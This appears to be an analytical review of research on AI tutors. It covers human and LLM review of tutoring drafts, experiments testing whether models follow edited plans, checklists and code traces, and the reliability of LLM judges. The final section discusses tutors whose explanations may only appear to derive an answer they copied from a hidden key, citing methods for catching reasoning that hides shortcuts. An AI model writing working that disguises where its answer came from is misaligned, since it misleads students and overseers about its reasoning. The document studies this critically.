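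These were a minority of DeepSeek-V3's replies. An LLM judge rated DeepSeek-V3's reply better than the original turn in 84.6% of comparisons, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in 87.1%. The judge agreed with human graders on about 90% of individual criteria. The original turns were written from flows that people had approved. That review probably removed some nonsense, but it did not make the tutoring especially good.

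### An LLM verifier for 150,000 more

To build a much larger set of dialogues for training tutors, the researchers ran the same process on another collection of maths problems and replaced the human reviewers with an LLM verifier. This produced 150,000 dialogues. At a minute per flow, human review would have taken about 2,500 hours.

The paper does not report the verifier's rejection rate or how often the verifier agreed with people. Measuring agreement would have taken little extra work, since the researchers already had human verdicts on 5,910 flows.

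A small maths model trained partly on these dialogues had an average win rate of 37.0% on the benchmark, compared with 23.6% for a standard version of the same model. The dialogues were evidently useful for training. But the researchers did not train another model on unverified dialogues, so the improvement does not show whether the verifier helped. (A general-purpose model of the same size and family, without this training, scored 54.7%.)

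### Reading every message in the LearnLM trial

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by a team from Google and Eedi, reports a trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. The trial ran on Eedi's maths platform in May and June 2025. When students got the first question of a unit wrong, the control group received a prewritten hint and the tutoring group got a chat. The platform randomly assigned each chat to either a human tutor alone or LearnLM supervised by a human. LearnLM is a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash fine-tuned for teaching.

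The same 17 experienced teachers did both jobs. As supervisors, they could approve, edit or replace each of LearnLM's drafts, and were to send only messages they would be satisfied to have written.

The supervisors had no plan for the conversation, but LearnLM's prompt did include the student's likely misconception, which the platform could identify because each wrong option in Eedi's multiple-choice questions corresponds to a particular one. The prompt also included an explanation of the correct answer and instructions to ask one short question at a time and not to give the answer away.

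LearnLM wrote 3,617 drafts, and the supervisors sent 2,691 (74.4%) unchanged. In another 2%, they changed only one or two characters, usually an emoji. Half of all edits changed 59 characters or fewer. When tutors reviewed the edits after the trial, they found five factual errors and no harmful content.

The five errors are only the ones that the supervisors caught. The researchers describe this search as a review of edited and rewritten drafts, and the supervisors had already corrected all five during the trial. Any error in a draft that a supervisor approved would be among the other 2,691 messages, which apparently nobody checked again. There may have been few such errors or none, since the questions were short and the model had the answers, but the trial can't show this.

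### What the students learned

The researchers estimated the chance of success on three measures, adjusting for students' earlier performance. The brackets show 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% chance of containing the true value if the statistical model is right.

| Measure | Prewritten hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% [63.8, 66.9] | 91.2% [88.5, 93.6] | 93.0% [90.4, 95.3] |
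| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% [85.7, 88.0] | 94.9% [92.6, 96.8] | 95.4% [93.1, 97.1] |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% [54.2, 58.2] | 60.7% [55.8, 65.4] | 66.2% [61.1, 71.2] |

Students clearly corrected more mistakes after a chat than after a hint. Within a unit, chats with supervised LearnLM and chats with a human tutor alone worked about equally well. On the next unit, which tests transfer to a new topic, students did 5.5 percentage points better after the LearnLM chats (interval −1.4 to +12.4). The estimated probability that LearnLM was better is 93.6%, but the interval includes no difference and a small disadvantage.

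The interval is probably also too narrow. The comparison uses 704 chats from at most 74 students. The analysis adjusts for each student's earlier performance, but apparently treats chats with the same student as otherwise independent.

A human was in charge of both kinds of chat, and no student received unreviewed drafts from LearnLM. The results therefore support combining a model with a supervisor, but they do not show how much the supervisor contributed. The median edit was small, so the supervisor may have contributed little, although a few well-timed edits could have made a large difference if they kept students from giving up.

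### What an outline could have caught

The researchers sorted the 926 edits by their main purpose. Pacing accounted for 44.3%, factual or contextual clarity for 33.6%, and tone for 19.5%.

Most pacing edits let a student move on after finding the right answer. LearnLM tended to follow a right answer with a question about the reasoning, and one tutor described the typical student's response as "I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" Someone writing an outline beforehand can't know whether the student will understand the answer or guess it, or how much patience they will have left. Tutors also added personal touches that an outline can't supply, such as greeting a student they had already helped twice that week.

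People reviewing an outline would not have caught the five factual errors either, because all five arose as the model responded to something a student had just written. In two of them, LearnLM misidentified the option the student had chosen. In another, it wrote "triangle" in Chinese characters in an English sentence.

Some of the edits were predictable, though. The prompt told LearnLM to use "a creative variety of emojis", and the supervisors kept deleting them. The prompt also let LearnLM follow a right answer by either returning to the lesson or probing further in case the student had guessed, and LearnLM evidently probed more often than the tutors liked. Patterns like these could be corrected by changing the prompt once instead of editing hundreds of messages.

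A plan could also contain a stopping rule, such as at most one further question after a correct answer. Choosing the rule takes teaching judgement. Requiring every objective, as SocraticRepair does, would probably have annoyed these students even more.

An outline might have helped most with the edits for clarity. One LearnLM draft about a graph included a question about what subtracting 0 from 20 "tells you in this context", and the tutor changed this to a question about how many students were in the class. If an outline had listed finding the class size as the student's next step, the tutor could have seen at once that the draft question was roundabout, and the model might have written a clearer one in the first place. The researchers do not report how many of the roughly 310 clarity edits were like this.

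### Approval and attention

An acceptance rate of 74.4% could mean that the drafts were good or that the supervising tutors were not reading closely. The tutors were experienced and made plenty of small changes, so they clearly read many of the drafts, but they may not have had much time for each one.

After the trial, the researchers ran an informal simulation in which some tutors played students and opened new chats until the other tutors could not keep up. Tutors averaged 2.3 simultaneous chats when they wrote every message themselves and 3.5 when they supervised LearnLM. Each supervised chat took longer (5.1 minutes instead of 3.9), but the researchers estimated that supervisors could still complete about 41 chats an hour instead of 35. With about eight turns in a typical chat, that leaves 11 seconds per turn, including the time to read the student's message, which is enough to read one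 line but not to look back through the chat for a contradiction. Supervisors in the real trial probably had longer, because the simulation pushed tutors to their limit.

Teachers who review written feedback accept a similar share. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) studied 117 teachers who used the Tutoria platform. The teacher marks a student's short answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect, and a language model drafts the feedback. The teachers sent 1,050 of 1,349 drafts (77.8%) without changes.

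Fifty-seven teachers, about half, never edited a draft, while the tenth who edited most often changed about two thirds of theirs or more. Teachers reviewed 11.5 drafts on average, but a few accounted for a large share, so many must have seen only a handful. A teacher who edits at the average rate and sees three drafts has a 47% chance of changing none of them, so a teacher with no edits did not necessarily approve drafts blindly. Small numbers also make some teachers look like unusually heavy editors.

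When teachers edited drafts, they mostly shortened them, from an average of 48 words to 41. Some edits reflected disagreement with the model, as when a teacher replaced its congratulations with a remark that the answer was "very generic and incomplete". A program given only the drafts could predict moderately well which ones teachers would change, scoring 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect (interval 0.54 to 0.77). A platform could use such predictions to direct teachers to doubtful drafts. However, because the program predicts what teachers tend to change, it would not flag fluent mistakes that they usually miss.

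Borchers and colleagues warn that teachers may accept a draft without agreeing with it or trusting it, because they are short of time or find editing too much work. To tell whether drafts are accepted because they are good or because reviewers are inattentive, researchers could plant known errors and count how many the reviewers catch, while keeping those errors from reaching students. Neither the LearnLM trial nor the Tutoria study did this.

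### A contradiction spread over several lines

Some errors are hard to see in any single message. *A Semi-Automated System for Generating Dialogue-Based TTS Lessons Using Large Language Models* (Kumoi, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) describes one that an educator caught. The researchers kept full records of how two generated video lessons for Japanese high-school students changed before delivery, one with a single narrator and the other a conversation between an expert and a novice. An educator reviews the slides first and then the narration, so the slides serve partly as an outline of the script.

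Across the two lessons, the educator gave the model twelve instructions in five rounds and made further changes by hand. Many of the problems weren't factual errors. One output stopped mid-sentence. The educator removed an instruction in the narration to discuss a question in pairs, because an on-demand video can't support it. The educator also cut openings that repeated what the previous slide had announced, which a listener can't skip the way a reader can.

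The most serious error was in the conversation lesson, in an example that taught students how to make decisions by choosing where to buy a drink. The shop had to be within ten minutes' walk. The model stated that all four shops met this condition, but then gave a table in which one was fifteen minutes away, and the narration rejected that shop for being too far. The educator changed the distance to ten minutes and had the narration reject the shop for another reason that did apply.

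Each line of the original example is plausible by itself, so a supervisor approving one message at a time could easily have passed all of it, especially with other chats waiting. Noticing the problem requires comparing the condition, the table and the narration. That is easier with a good outline, which would put the condition and the distances in one place.

This is one error, and the people who built the system found it. Kumoi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody audited the lessons independently, so their records include only the errors that reviewers caught, as does the LearnLM team's count of five. They say stronger claims would require a study that measures the effort of reviewing and the errors that remain afterwards.

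### Showing reviewers the steps behind a draft

A reviewer can also see intermediate steps and final wording side by side. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tested this with essays rather than dialogues, in a University of Michigan economics course with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. For each criterion in the marking scheme, the tool highlights the relevant sentences in the essay, judges whether the student has met the criterion, and drafts a comment. The teaching assistant can move the highlight or reverse the judgement, and reversing it switches the draft between praise and a guiding question.

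The tool also guards against over-reliance by starting with an empty box for the final comment, so the assistant has to insert the draft or write something else. LearnLM's supervisors also had to act on every draft, but their easiest action was to approve it.

Students who received feedback written with the tool produced better revised essays than students whose assistants worked without AI, by 0.5 standard deviations as graded by GPT-4o, but they scored no better on a later test. The assistants spent about as long on each essay with or without the tool, but wrote more with it. On the second assignment, they averaged about 15 comments per first draft with the tool and 7.5 without it.

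The assistants' final judgements matched the tool's 88.7% of the time. When an expert marked 60 of the essays for the researchers, the tool's judgements matched the expert's 84.6% of the time. Seeing the tool's verdict first may have made the assistants more likely to agree with it. But the gap is small and the two figures cover different sets of essays, so this is only weak evidence of over-reliance.

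In interviews, the assistants said the tool made AI mistakes easy to find and correct. This is encouraging, but the other assistants had no AI drafts. Lu and colleagues would have needed a third group that saw the draft comments without the highlights and judgements to learn whether those features helped.

Neither these studies nor Al-Hossami and Bunescu measured how quickly reviewers work, or how many errors they catch, with and without an intermediate structure. The LearnLM simulation compared drafts with no drafts, and the KMP-Bench reviewers saw only outlines. A structure might even make reviewers worse at finding some errors. Someone who has just approved a plan may expect the dialogue to match it, and read too quickly to notice a false aside or a question that contains its own answer.

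The 451 flows that the KMP-Bench reviewers rejected would be good material for comparing reviewers with and without a structure, because people have already found flaws in them. A model could write each flow out as a dialogue, but the researchers would have to switch off the step in which the model refines the flow, since that step might repair the flaws.

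## Editing rubrics, checklists and traces to see whether the output follows

None of the teams described so far reports an intervention test, so their work doesn't show whether a teacher can correct a dialogue by editing its plan. Researchers have run such tests on simpler tasks, such as grading and tracing code, where a program can calculate what the output should be after each edit.

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, ran a large editing experiment with twelve models and four tasks. In each task, the model wrote an intermediate structure and then a decision that should follow from it by a fixed rule. The researchers edited the structure so that exactly one new decision was correct, then asked the model to decide again.

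### A chemistry grade and its checklist

One task is to grade students' answers to college chemistry questions. The model receives a question, a student's answer and a checklist of six to eight items. It marks each item true or false, and the grade is the number of items marked true.

In the paper's main example, a student explains why removing each further electron from a silicon atom takes more energy. Qwen-3 8B, a small open model, correctly marked seven of the eight checklist items true and gave a grade of 7. The researchers then changed one item, on how potential energy relates to ionisation energy, from true to false. They left the question and the student's answer in the prompt. They presented the edited checklist as the start of the model's reply, so the model only had to fill in the grade. It wrote 6, as the edited checklist requires.

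This edit introduces an error into a correct checklist. When the model's own checklist is wrong, the researchers replace it with the correct one. For another student's answer to the same question, Qwen-3 8B gave a grade of 6, but the correct checklist had only two true items. Given that checklist, the model changed the grade to 2. The new grade is right, and the researchers present this as a success. However, the model's original checklist had four items marked true, not six as they assume, so the grade did not match the checklist even before the edit.

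Somov and colleagues calculate two scores. Let m be the structure the model wrote, y the model's decision, and C(m) the decision the fixed rule gives for m. After the edit, these become m*, y* and C(m*).

- Agreement before the edit is the share of cases in which y = C(m).
- Agreement before and after the edit is the share in which y = C(m) and also y* = C(m*).

Suppose a model grades ten answers, and eight of the grades match its own checklists. After the checklists are edited, six of those eight still match, and so does one of the other two. The first score is 0.8. The second is 0.6, because it counts only grades that matched both before and after the edits. The gap of 0.2 is the share of answers whose grades matched before the edits but not after. The first silicon answer counts towards both scores, and the second counts towards neither, even though its final grade was right.

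### Twelve models on four tasks

The other three tasks work in the same way:

- In AVeriTeC, the model answers yes-or-no questions about a claim and decides whether the evidence supports or refutes it. The researchers flip some of the answers.
- In TabFact, the model writes a formal query to test a statement about a table, then gives the query's result. The researchers change a column or an operator in the query.
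- In CRUXEval, the model traces a short Python function line by line and gives the value it returns. The researchers change a variable in the trace.

The twelve models are open ones from the Qwen 3, Llama 3, Falcon 3 and Gemma 2 families, with between 1.7 billion and 235 billion parameters. The researchers switched off the built-in reasoning of the Qwen models to make the comparison fair. Averaging the scores of all twelve gives these results:

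| Task | Agreement before the edit | Agreement after the edit | Both | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grades | 63% | 58% | 46% | 18 |
| Fact checks (AVeriTeC) | 70% | 55% | 46% | 24 |
| Table queries (TabFact) | 29% | 48% | 22% | 7 |
| Code traces (CRUXEval) | 46% | 30% | 23% | 24 |

Somov and colleagues report an average gap of about 18 to 23 points on three of the tasks, which matches the results for the eleven models other than the largest, Qwen3-235B. They interpret this to mean that models treat an intermediate structure as useful context but do not reliably base the decision on it.

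The gap is hard to interpret, though. It looks small for table queries mainly because the models' outputs rarely matched their own queries in the first place. Llama-3.2 3B has a gap of zero on that task because all its scores there were zero.

A gap can also arise when a model doesn't tend to ignore edits. A model that sometimes miscounts will miscount some edited checklists too, and each such error adds to the gap if the first count was right. This probably explains much of the result for chemistry grades. Qwen-3 32B's grades matched its own checklists 85% of the time and the edited ones 86% of the time, while Llama-3.1 70B's grades matched more often after the edits (77%) than before (70%). Both models evidently used the edited checklists about as well as their own.

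For the code traces, by contrast, agreement fell sharply after the edit. Qwen3-235B, the largest model, gave the answer that its own trace implied in 74% of cases, the best score of any model. After the edit, it gave the answer that the edited trace implied in only 17%. It passed both tests in 16% of cases, or about one in five of those where its answer had matched its original trace.

### Why a capable model may ignore the edit

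The paper illustrates an edited trace with a function that adds 1 to its input and then doubles the result. For an input of 3, the correct trace gives y = 4, and the function returns 8. The researchers change the trace to y = 7, so a model that follows the trace should answer 14. But the prompt still contains the function and the input, so a model that works from those will still answer 8.

A model that programs better is more likely to have this alternative. Among the Qwen models, agreement before the edit rose from 26% for the smallest to 74% for the largest, while agreement after the edit fell from 26% to 17%, though the 8-billion-parameter model reached 35%. Llama-3.1 70B, also a capable model, had the highest agreement after the edit, at 47%, so ability alone doesn't determine whether a model follows the trace.

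In the chemistry grading task, the models were right only 27% of the time without a checklist, so they couldn't rely much on their own judgment when a checklist changed. In the fact-checking task, the eleven models tested without a checklist judged 82% of claims correctly, but only about 61% when they had to fill in a checklist first. The fact-checking instructions also don't specify how the yes-or-no answers combine into a verdict, so some of the mismatches may be reasonable disagreements about the rule.

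Answering 8 may not be a mistake. The function does return 8, the prompt asked the model to simulate it, and the standard prompt included no warning that someone might have changed the trace. A user who had made a typing error in the trace would want 8, but a user who edits an intermediate structure on purpose needs the output to change. The model can't tell whether an edit is deliberate unless the prompt makes that clear.

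Somov and colleagues do not report how often a wrong answer after an edit matched the original answer. That figure would show directly how many failures were shortcuts and how many were arithmetic slips.

### Corrections worked less often than introduced errors

Most models followed an edit more often when it introduced an error than when it corrected one. The difference was clearest for chemistry grades and table queries, and smallest for fact checks. This is discouraging for teachers, who will edit plans mostly to correct errors.

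One possible reason is that the model misreads the input twice. In one of the paper's examples, a function converts "hi" to capitals and adds an exclamation mark, but the model's trace leaves the letters in lower case. If the model overlooked the conversion while writing the trace, it may overlook it again when it answers, even when given a corrected trace.

The comparison between corrections and introduced errors also involves different problems. The researchers could correct a structure only if the model had got it wrong, which tends to happen on hard problems, and they introduced errors only into structures that the model had got right. Corrections can also be larger, as in the silicon example, where the correction changed two items and the introduced error changed one. Giving each model a correct and a faulty structure for the same problem would show whether the direction of the edit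 itself matters.

### Letting a program make the decision

Somov and colleagues then tried three ways of making the decision follow the structure. In the most effective one, the model passes its structure to a tool, a small program that applies the fixed rule and makes the decision instead of the model. For a chemistry grade, the model sends a list of true and false values, and the tool counts the true ones.

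They tested eight models with tools and report gaps below 3 points in most cases. Some small models still struggled to write out the list for the chemistry grades, which left gaps of 26 points for Gemma-2 2B and 18 for Falcon-3 3B. (The paper's text and its main table disagree about some of the gaps without tools, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.)

The researchers conclude that much of the original gap came from difficulty in applying the rule, but that the strong models had been bypassing the code traces. The experiment can't really separate these explanations, because a tool removes both the calculation and the shortcut. If a fixed rule turns the structure into the output, a program should apply it, so a developer may not need to know which explanation is right.

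This can lower accuracy when the structure is wrong. With the tool, average accuracy fell from 49% to 28% on table queries, from 40% to 30% on code and from 59% to 50% on fact checks, and it barely changed on chemistry grades. Badly formed tool calls may account for some of this. But a model that writes a faulty query can still give the right verdict by looking at the table, which a tool that just runs the query can't do. Checking the structure therefore matters more when the output follows it closely.

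### Stronger instructions and training

The other two methods left the decision to the model. Two stronger prompts warned that someone might have altered the structure and told the model to trust it over the original input. The strongest prompt called the structure "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" and said compliance was all that mattered.

For the training method, the researchers used pairs of replies to edited structures, and trained two models to prefer the reply that followed the edit over the one that kept the old decision. The table gives the share of cases in which each model's reply matched the structure both before and after the edit.

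| Task | Qwen-3 8B: standard prompt | Strongest prompt | Trained | Llama-3.1 8B: standard prompt | Strongest prompt | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grades | 52% | 63% | 73% | 27% | 17% | 29% |
| Fact checks | 31% | 21% | 29% | 26% | 35% | 29% |
| Table queries | 19% | 19% | 26% | 17% | 9% | 18% |
| Code traces | 30% | 30% | 37% | 22% | 25% | 34% |

Stronger prompt wording improved some results and worsened others. Somov and colleagues conclude that it helps little, which is true of these two models but understates the effect on some larger ones. The strongest prompt raised Qwen-3 32B from 50% to 76% and Llama-3.1 70B from 59% to 75% on fact checks, and Qwen3-235B from 70% to 86% on chemistry grades. It had no effect on Qwen3-235B on code traces, the task that most encouraged the shortcut.

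On fact checks, the same prompt reduced Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 40% to zero. Guessing would do better, since there are only two possible verdicts. The model was probably answering in a form that the researchers' software could not read, so its fact-checking scores are weak evidence about whether it followed the checklist.

Training helped more consistently, but only one model made a large gain, and only on one task. On fact checks, training made Qwen-3 8B much more accurate (63% to 92%) and much more consistent with its own checklists (72% to 93%), but no better at following edits. A developer who measured only how often the model's decisions matched its unedited checklists would have missed this lack of improvement.

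### Graders that keep to their own standard

*EDIT* (2026) describes a test that edits a marking scheme, which is also a kind of specification, so that the score should change by a known amount. The model's change in score divided by the correct change is 1 if the model follows the new scheme exactly, and less than 1 if it reacts too little. Averages of this ratio can mislead, because a model that overreacts to half the edits and underreacts to the rest can still average 1. None of the systems did well when the researchers rescaled the total number of points. For example, a grader might still give an answer 7 points after the question's total rose from 10 to 20.

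*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a more extreme failure. Researchers took 1,000 health conversations with replies written by Gemma and LLaMA models, and reversed the criterion that an LLM judge had graded each reply against. The judge should then have reversed its verdict, but it did so for only 16.8% of the Gemma replies and 32.2% of the LLaMA replies.

If a teacher edits a plan and the new dialogue doesn't follow it, a second conformance check that uses a judge like this one might not catch the failure. The judge could pass the dialogue because it is good tutoring in general, or because it matches the plan one would normally expect.

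### Knowing what a learner lacks, and teaching it

Tutors can also depend on an estimate of what the student knows. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues reviewed, 20 included an explicit estimate, and in 14 of those the tutor used it to choose its next action.

Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, used a game to test whether identifying what a learner lacks leads to better teaching. A learner starts at the top of a network and moves down it, collecting rewards. The learner knows only some of the connections and takes the best route they allow. The teacher sees the whole network and the learner's route, and may show the learner one connection.

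In one of the paper's examples, the learner's route earns 4 points and ends at a stop worth 1. The junction just before that stop also leads to one worth 3. The learner would have gone there if they had known about the connection, so they must not know about it. Revealing it raises the total to 6, whereas revealing another connection, to a stop worth nothing, would leave the total at 4.

The researchers tested twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most taught well without help, and their choices fitted a mathematical model of a teacher who works out what the learner doesn't know. In a further experiment with 15 practice rounds, some of the simulated teachers marked three connections that the learner probably did not know before they taught, others marked three connections to high-value points, and the rest taught directly. All then played five test rounds without marking connections.

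The models did the marking well, tending to choose connections that the learner was likely to lack, but they did not reliably teach better afterwards, and several taught worse. Marking the high-value points harmed their teaching most. When people did the same experiment, marking the unknown connections had improved their teaching, and the benefit lasted into the test rounds.

Harootonian and colleagues conclude that completing an intermediate step and using it to choose an action are separate abilities. This is plausible, but their experiment supports it only indirectly. The test rounds had no marking step, so they measured whether a habit carried over from practice. The practice rounds are more relevant because the model taught immediately after marking, and there too some models did worse than without the step. Many models also scored close to the maximum without the step, so there was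 little room for improvement. The researchers also did not edit the marks. A true intervention test would have replaced them with connections the learner obviously knew and checked whether the teaching changed.

### Removing a student's errors from the prompt

Borchers and Shou (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, removed information instead of changing it. They used 75 moments from sessions in which ten children solved equations with the tutoring program Lynnette while a parent helped. For each moment, a model suggested messages the parent could send. Its prompt contained the child's correct steps and errors, the program's hints, its suggested next step and the skills involved.

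The researchers removed each of these five pieces of information in turn and had three models (GPT-4o, Llama3-70B and Llama3-8B) write the suggestions again, for 1,350 responses in all. They measured how much each removal changed the meaning of the responses. The change was statistically significant in only one of the fifteen combinations of model and missing information, when Llama3-70B was not given the child's errors (p = 0.035).

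Even the one positive result is weak, because fifteen independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have about a 54% chance of producing at least one false positive.

The negative results are also weaker than they look, because the test was very strict. Borchers and Shou estimated how much difference to expect by chance by shuffling all the responses and comparing random pairs, most of which came from different moments, often with different equations. A removal therefore had to change the suggestion more than switching to a different moment typically would, so a model could adapt sensibly to a child's error and still fail. Running the same full prompt twice would have given a fairer baseline. Even after a removal, the prompt still contained the conversation between parent and child, which might mention the error.

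The published examples still suggest a real problem. One child was stuck on 4x − 2 = 6 and had already looked at several hints. Llama3-8B suggested asking what the child thought they should do next to solve for x, a question that would suit almost any equation. Yet this model scored highest of the three on an automated rating of tutoring messages, with 68% of its responses to errors rated sound, compared with 55% for GPT-4o and 47% for Llama3-70B. A generic question breaks few rules of good tutoring, so a tutor can score well on ratings of single messages while paying little attention to the student.

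These models are from 2024, but *MUSE* (2026) found a related weakness when it tested whether programming tutors support the approach a student proposes to a problem with several solutions. When the student's idea was correct, three of the four models supported it more often, by 12 to 20 percentage points, if the tutor asked for it first. Asking helped less reliably when the student's reasoning was wrong. Training a Gemma model for the task, without ever giving it a list of possible solutions, raised its support rate from 51% to 61% for correct ideas and from 42% to 60% for mistaken ones. *MUSE* concludes that giving a tutor the solutions is not enough, and that it must also learn to adapt its guidance to the student's reasoning.

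### From a grade to a dialogue

None of these experiments edited a plan for a tutoring dialogue. The closest, *Breaking the Chain*, used open models without built-in reasoning, most of them small by current standards. A current model with reasoning switched on would probably follow explicit instructions better. But it would also be better at working out a lesson without the plan, and the code traces show that this kind of ability can make edits less effective.

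A dialogue also has no single correct output. When a checklist goes from seven true items to six, the grade must be 6, but many different questions could carry out the same step of a plan. Researchers would have to choose edits with obvious effects on the dialogue, such as different numbers or a missing step, or rely on a judge. They also can't use a simple program for the final stage, which was the most effective remedy for grades. MWPTutor, which fixes the order of its moves and tests each line, comes about as close to such a program as a tutor can.

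Al-Hossami and Bunescu found that up to 98.7% of debugging conversations matched their trajectories, but the models had written those trajectories themselves and nobody had edited them. The high scores therefore don't show whether the output would follow an edited trajectory. Qwen3-235B's 74% on code traces also measured agreement before an edit, and it was a poor predictor of whether the output followed the edited traces.

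There are reasons to expect dialogues to follow their trajectories more closely. The prompt for the second call in that pipeline tells the model to write one question for each step of the trajectory, so following the trajectory is the whole task. In *Breaking the Chain*, the structure was only an intermediate step toward grading an answer or running a function. The trajectory also contains information the model can't find elsewhere, such as which inferences to ask for and in what order. The same was true of the chemistry checklists, which the stronger models followed fairly well.

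The model is most likely to depart from an edited trajectory when the edit conflicts with something else in the prompt. The second call still includes all four original inputs, which are enough to write a standard conversation without a trajectory. Suppose an instructor changes the inputs in the `square_average` trajectory from 1 and 3 to 2 and 4 so that the results are whole numbers: the function returns 16 when it should return 9. The failed test in the prompt still has 1, 3 and 6.25, and the model may well go back to those numbers or mix the two sets. If the instructor instead merges two steps into one, nothing in the prompt contradicts the edit, so the model is less likely to depart from it.

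Evidence from other open-ended work suggests that plans do influence the output, though not always as intended. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) examined 21,120 attempts by AI agents to fix software, using four models and eight variations of the plan. Without a plan, the agents fell back on routines from their training, which were often incomplete. A poor plan led to worse results than no plan. Adding sensible stages near the start could also worsen the results, particularly when those stages did not suit the way the model normally solved problems. Similarly, a step that a teacher adds to improve a tutoring plan might make the dialogue worse, if the model follows the new step awkwardly and handles the rest less well.

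An instructor can reduce the risk of a bypass by changing the other inputs along with the trajectory, so that the failed test and the new steps use the same numbers. A developer could also leave the misconception and the failed test out of the second call, so that the model would have to get them from the trajectory. The model would still need the student's code to ask about particular lines, and a model that can read the code can usually work out the bug.

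## A tutor with a hidden answer key: testing where its explanation came from

Many AI tutors have the correct answer in their prompt while they explain a problem. Khan Academy's tutor, Khanmigo, looks up human-written steps, hints and solutions before it replies. *Khanmigo Math Computation and Tutoring Updates*, by the organisation's chief learning officer, Kristen DiCerbo, reports that staff made this change after reviewing conversations and finding that Khanmigo was more accurate with those materials.

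When a tutor model has the answer key, its explanation can look like a derivation even if it started from the answer, and a reader can't tell which happened. In 2026, Shen and colleagues published an audit that tried to find out by giving a tutor a private answer key and measuring what difference it made.

### Making the tutor answer early

The test used one small model, with about three billion parameters, and 1,000 word problems from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school maths questions. The model explained each problem with no answer key, with a correct key and with a wrong key. It was instructed to write as if it were deriving the answer.

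The researchers then cut each explanation at several points, gave the model only the part before the cut, and made it answer immediately. If the model already answers correctly after the first few words, it did not need the rest of the explanation to get the answer. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) introduced this method in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, where they used it to catch models that write plausible working while exploiting a shortcut, such as a correct answer disguised as a problem's ID number.

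The score for each explanation is an area under a curve:

A = Σ (f_{i+1} − f_i) × (p_i + p_{i+1}) / 2

Here f_i is the fraction of the explanation that remains at cut i, and p_i is 1 if the forced answer is right and 0 if wrong. The sum runs over neighbouring cuts, from 10% of the explanation to all of it.

In the sunscreen problem, if the model answers correctly only with the complete explanation, only the interval from 75% to 100% adds to the area, which is (1.00 − 0.75) × (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.125. If the model is right at every cut, the area is 1.00 − 0.10 = 0.900, the highest possible score. A high score therefore means that the model could give the answer early in the explanation.

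### The key was still in the prompt

The median area was 0.375 for explanations written without a key and 0.900 for those written with the correct key. This difference alone may not be enough to show that the explanations written with the key contained the answer from the start and only appeared to derive it.

But the key was still in the prompt when the researchers forced an answer, so the model could copy it. Even without an explanation to read, it answered 998 of the 1,000 problems correctly, so the high score would probably have been the same whatever the explanations said.

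Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in their main comparison, whereas the tutoring audit used different prompts. They gave the same prompts, which contained the disguised answer, to models that exploited shortcuts and models that didn't, so a difference in scores came from the models.

To fix this, Shen and colleagues masked the key. They took the explanations written with the correct key, put them under a prompt that contained only the question, and forced the model to answer again.

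| | Written without a key | Written with the key, key visible | Written with the key, key removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer from the first 10% | 11.3% | 99.7% | 12.6% |
| Median area | 0.375 | 0.900 | 0.375 |

Almost all of the apparent effect disappeared when the key was removed. The remaining gap of 1.3 percentage points is 13 problems out of 1,000, which could easily be chance.

The equal medians are weaker evidence than they look, because with only a few cuts the area can take only a few values, and two rather different sets of explanations could share a median. The researchers also compared average areas on the 746 problems where both explanations ended with the right answer. The difference was less than 0.01, and its confidence interval included zero. However, the 254 problems left out include every problem that the model got wrong without the key. Those are the problems where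 it needed the key most and was most likely to build an explanation around the number.

The result of the masked test also depends on the reader. It shows that this small model, answering immediately, could not get more information from the opening of a keyed explanation than from the opening of an ordinary one. A stronger model or an attentive teacher might notice an early hint that the small model missed.

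### When the key was wrong

A wrong key reduced the share of correct final answers from 78.2% to 61.3%. Of the 387 wrong responses, 272 (70%) ended with the key's number. A model could occasionally reach that number through its own mistake, but hardly 272 times, so the key was clearly influencing the output.

A typing error in a school's answer bank could therefore reach every student who asks about the affected problem. With this model, more than a quarter of the explanations would lead to the wrong number and present it as if the model had derived it.

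The model also reached the right answer 613 times when its prompt contained a wrong one. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, call reasoning post-hoc when the model did not need it to reach its answer. To create an example, they trained a model on questions that ended by stating the correct answer, and argued that any reasoning it then wrote could not have contributed to finding that answer. That is reasonable for their model because it had learned from keys that were always right. But the 613 correct answers in the audit can't have come from the key, so the presence of a key does not by itself make an explanation post-hoc.

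It is uncertain how much a larger model would be misled. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, as markers of physics answers. When given false solutions, the models deferred to them, which made their marks less accurate. They still tended to rank better answers above worse ones, so they were still partly judging the physics.

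*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes the opposite failure. Its judge models often ignored the reference answer when it conflicted with what they had learned in training, especially on well-known facts. Perhaps models rely on a supplied answer mainly when they can't work out the answer themselves. If so, a current model would reject most wrong answer keys for grade-school problems but might still follow one on a harder problem, where a student is also less likely to notice the error. This is a guess, because neither study had the models explain anything to a student.

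### What each test can establish

People could easily treat the audit's results as one finding about whether the tutor's explanations are honest, but they support different claims.

| Claim | Relevant test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The system has the answer | Force an answer with the key visible | Yes, even with no explanation |
| The key changes the output | Replace the correct key with a wrong one | Yes, in many cases |
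| The text reveals the answer early | Force an answer with the key removed | No more than text written without a key |

A developer needs the last test to prevent premature disclosure, and the test with wrong keys to learn how much damage an error in the answer bank could do. The first test mostly confirms that the model can read its prompt, though it would also help detect whether a tutor has access to an answer that nobody meant to give it.

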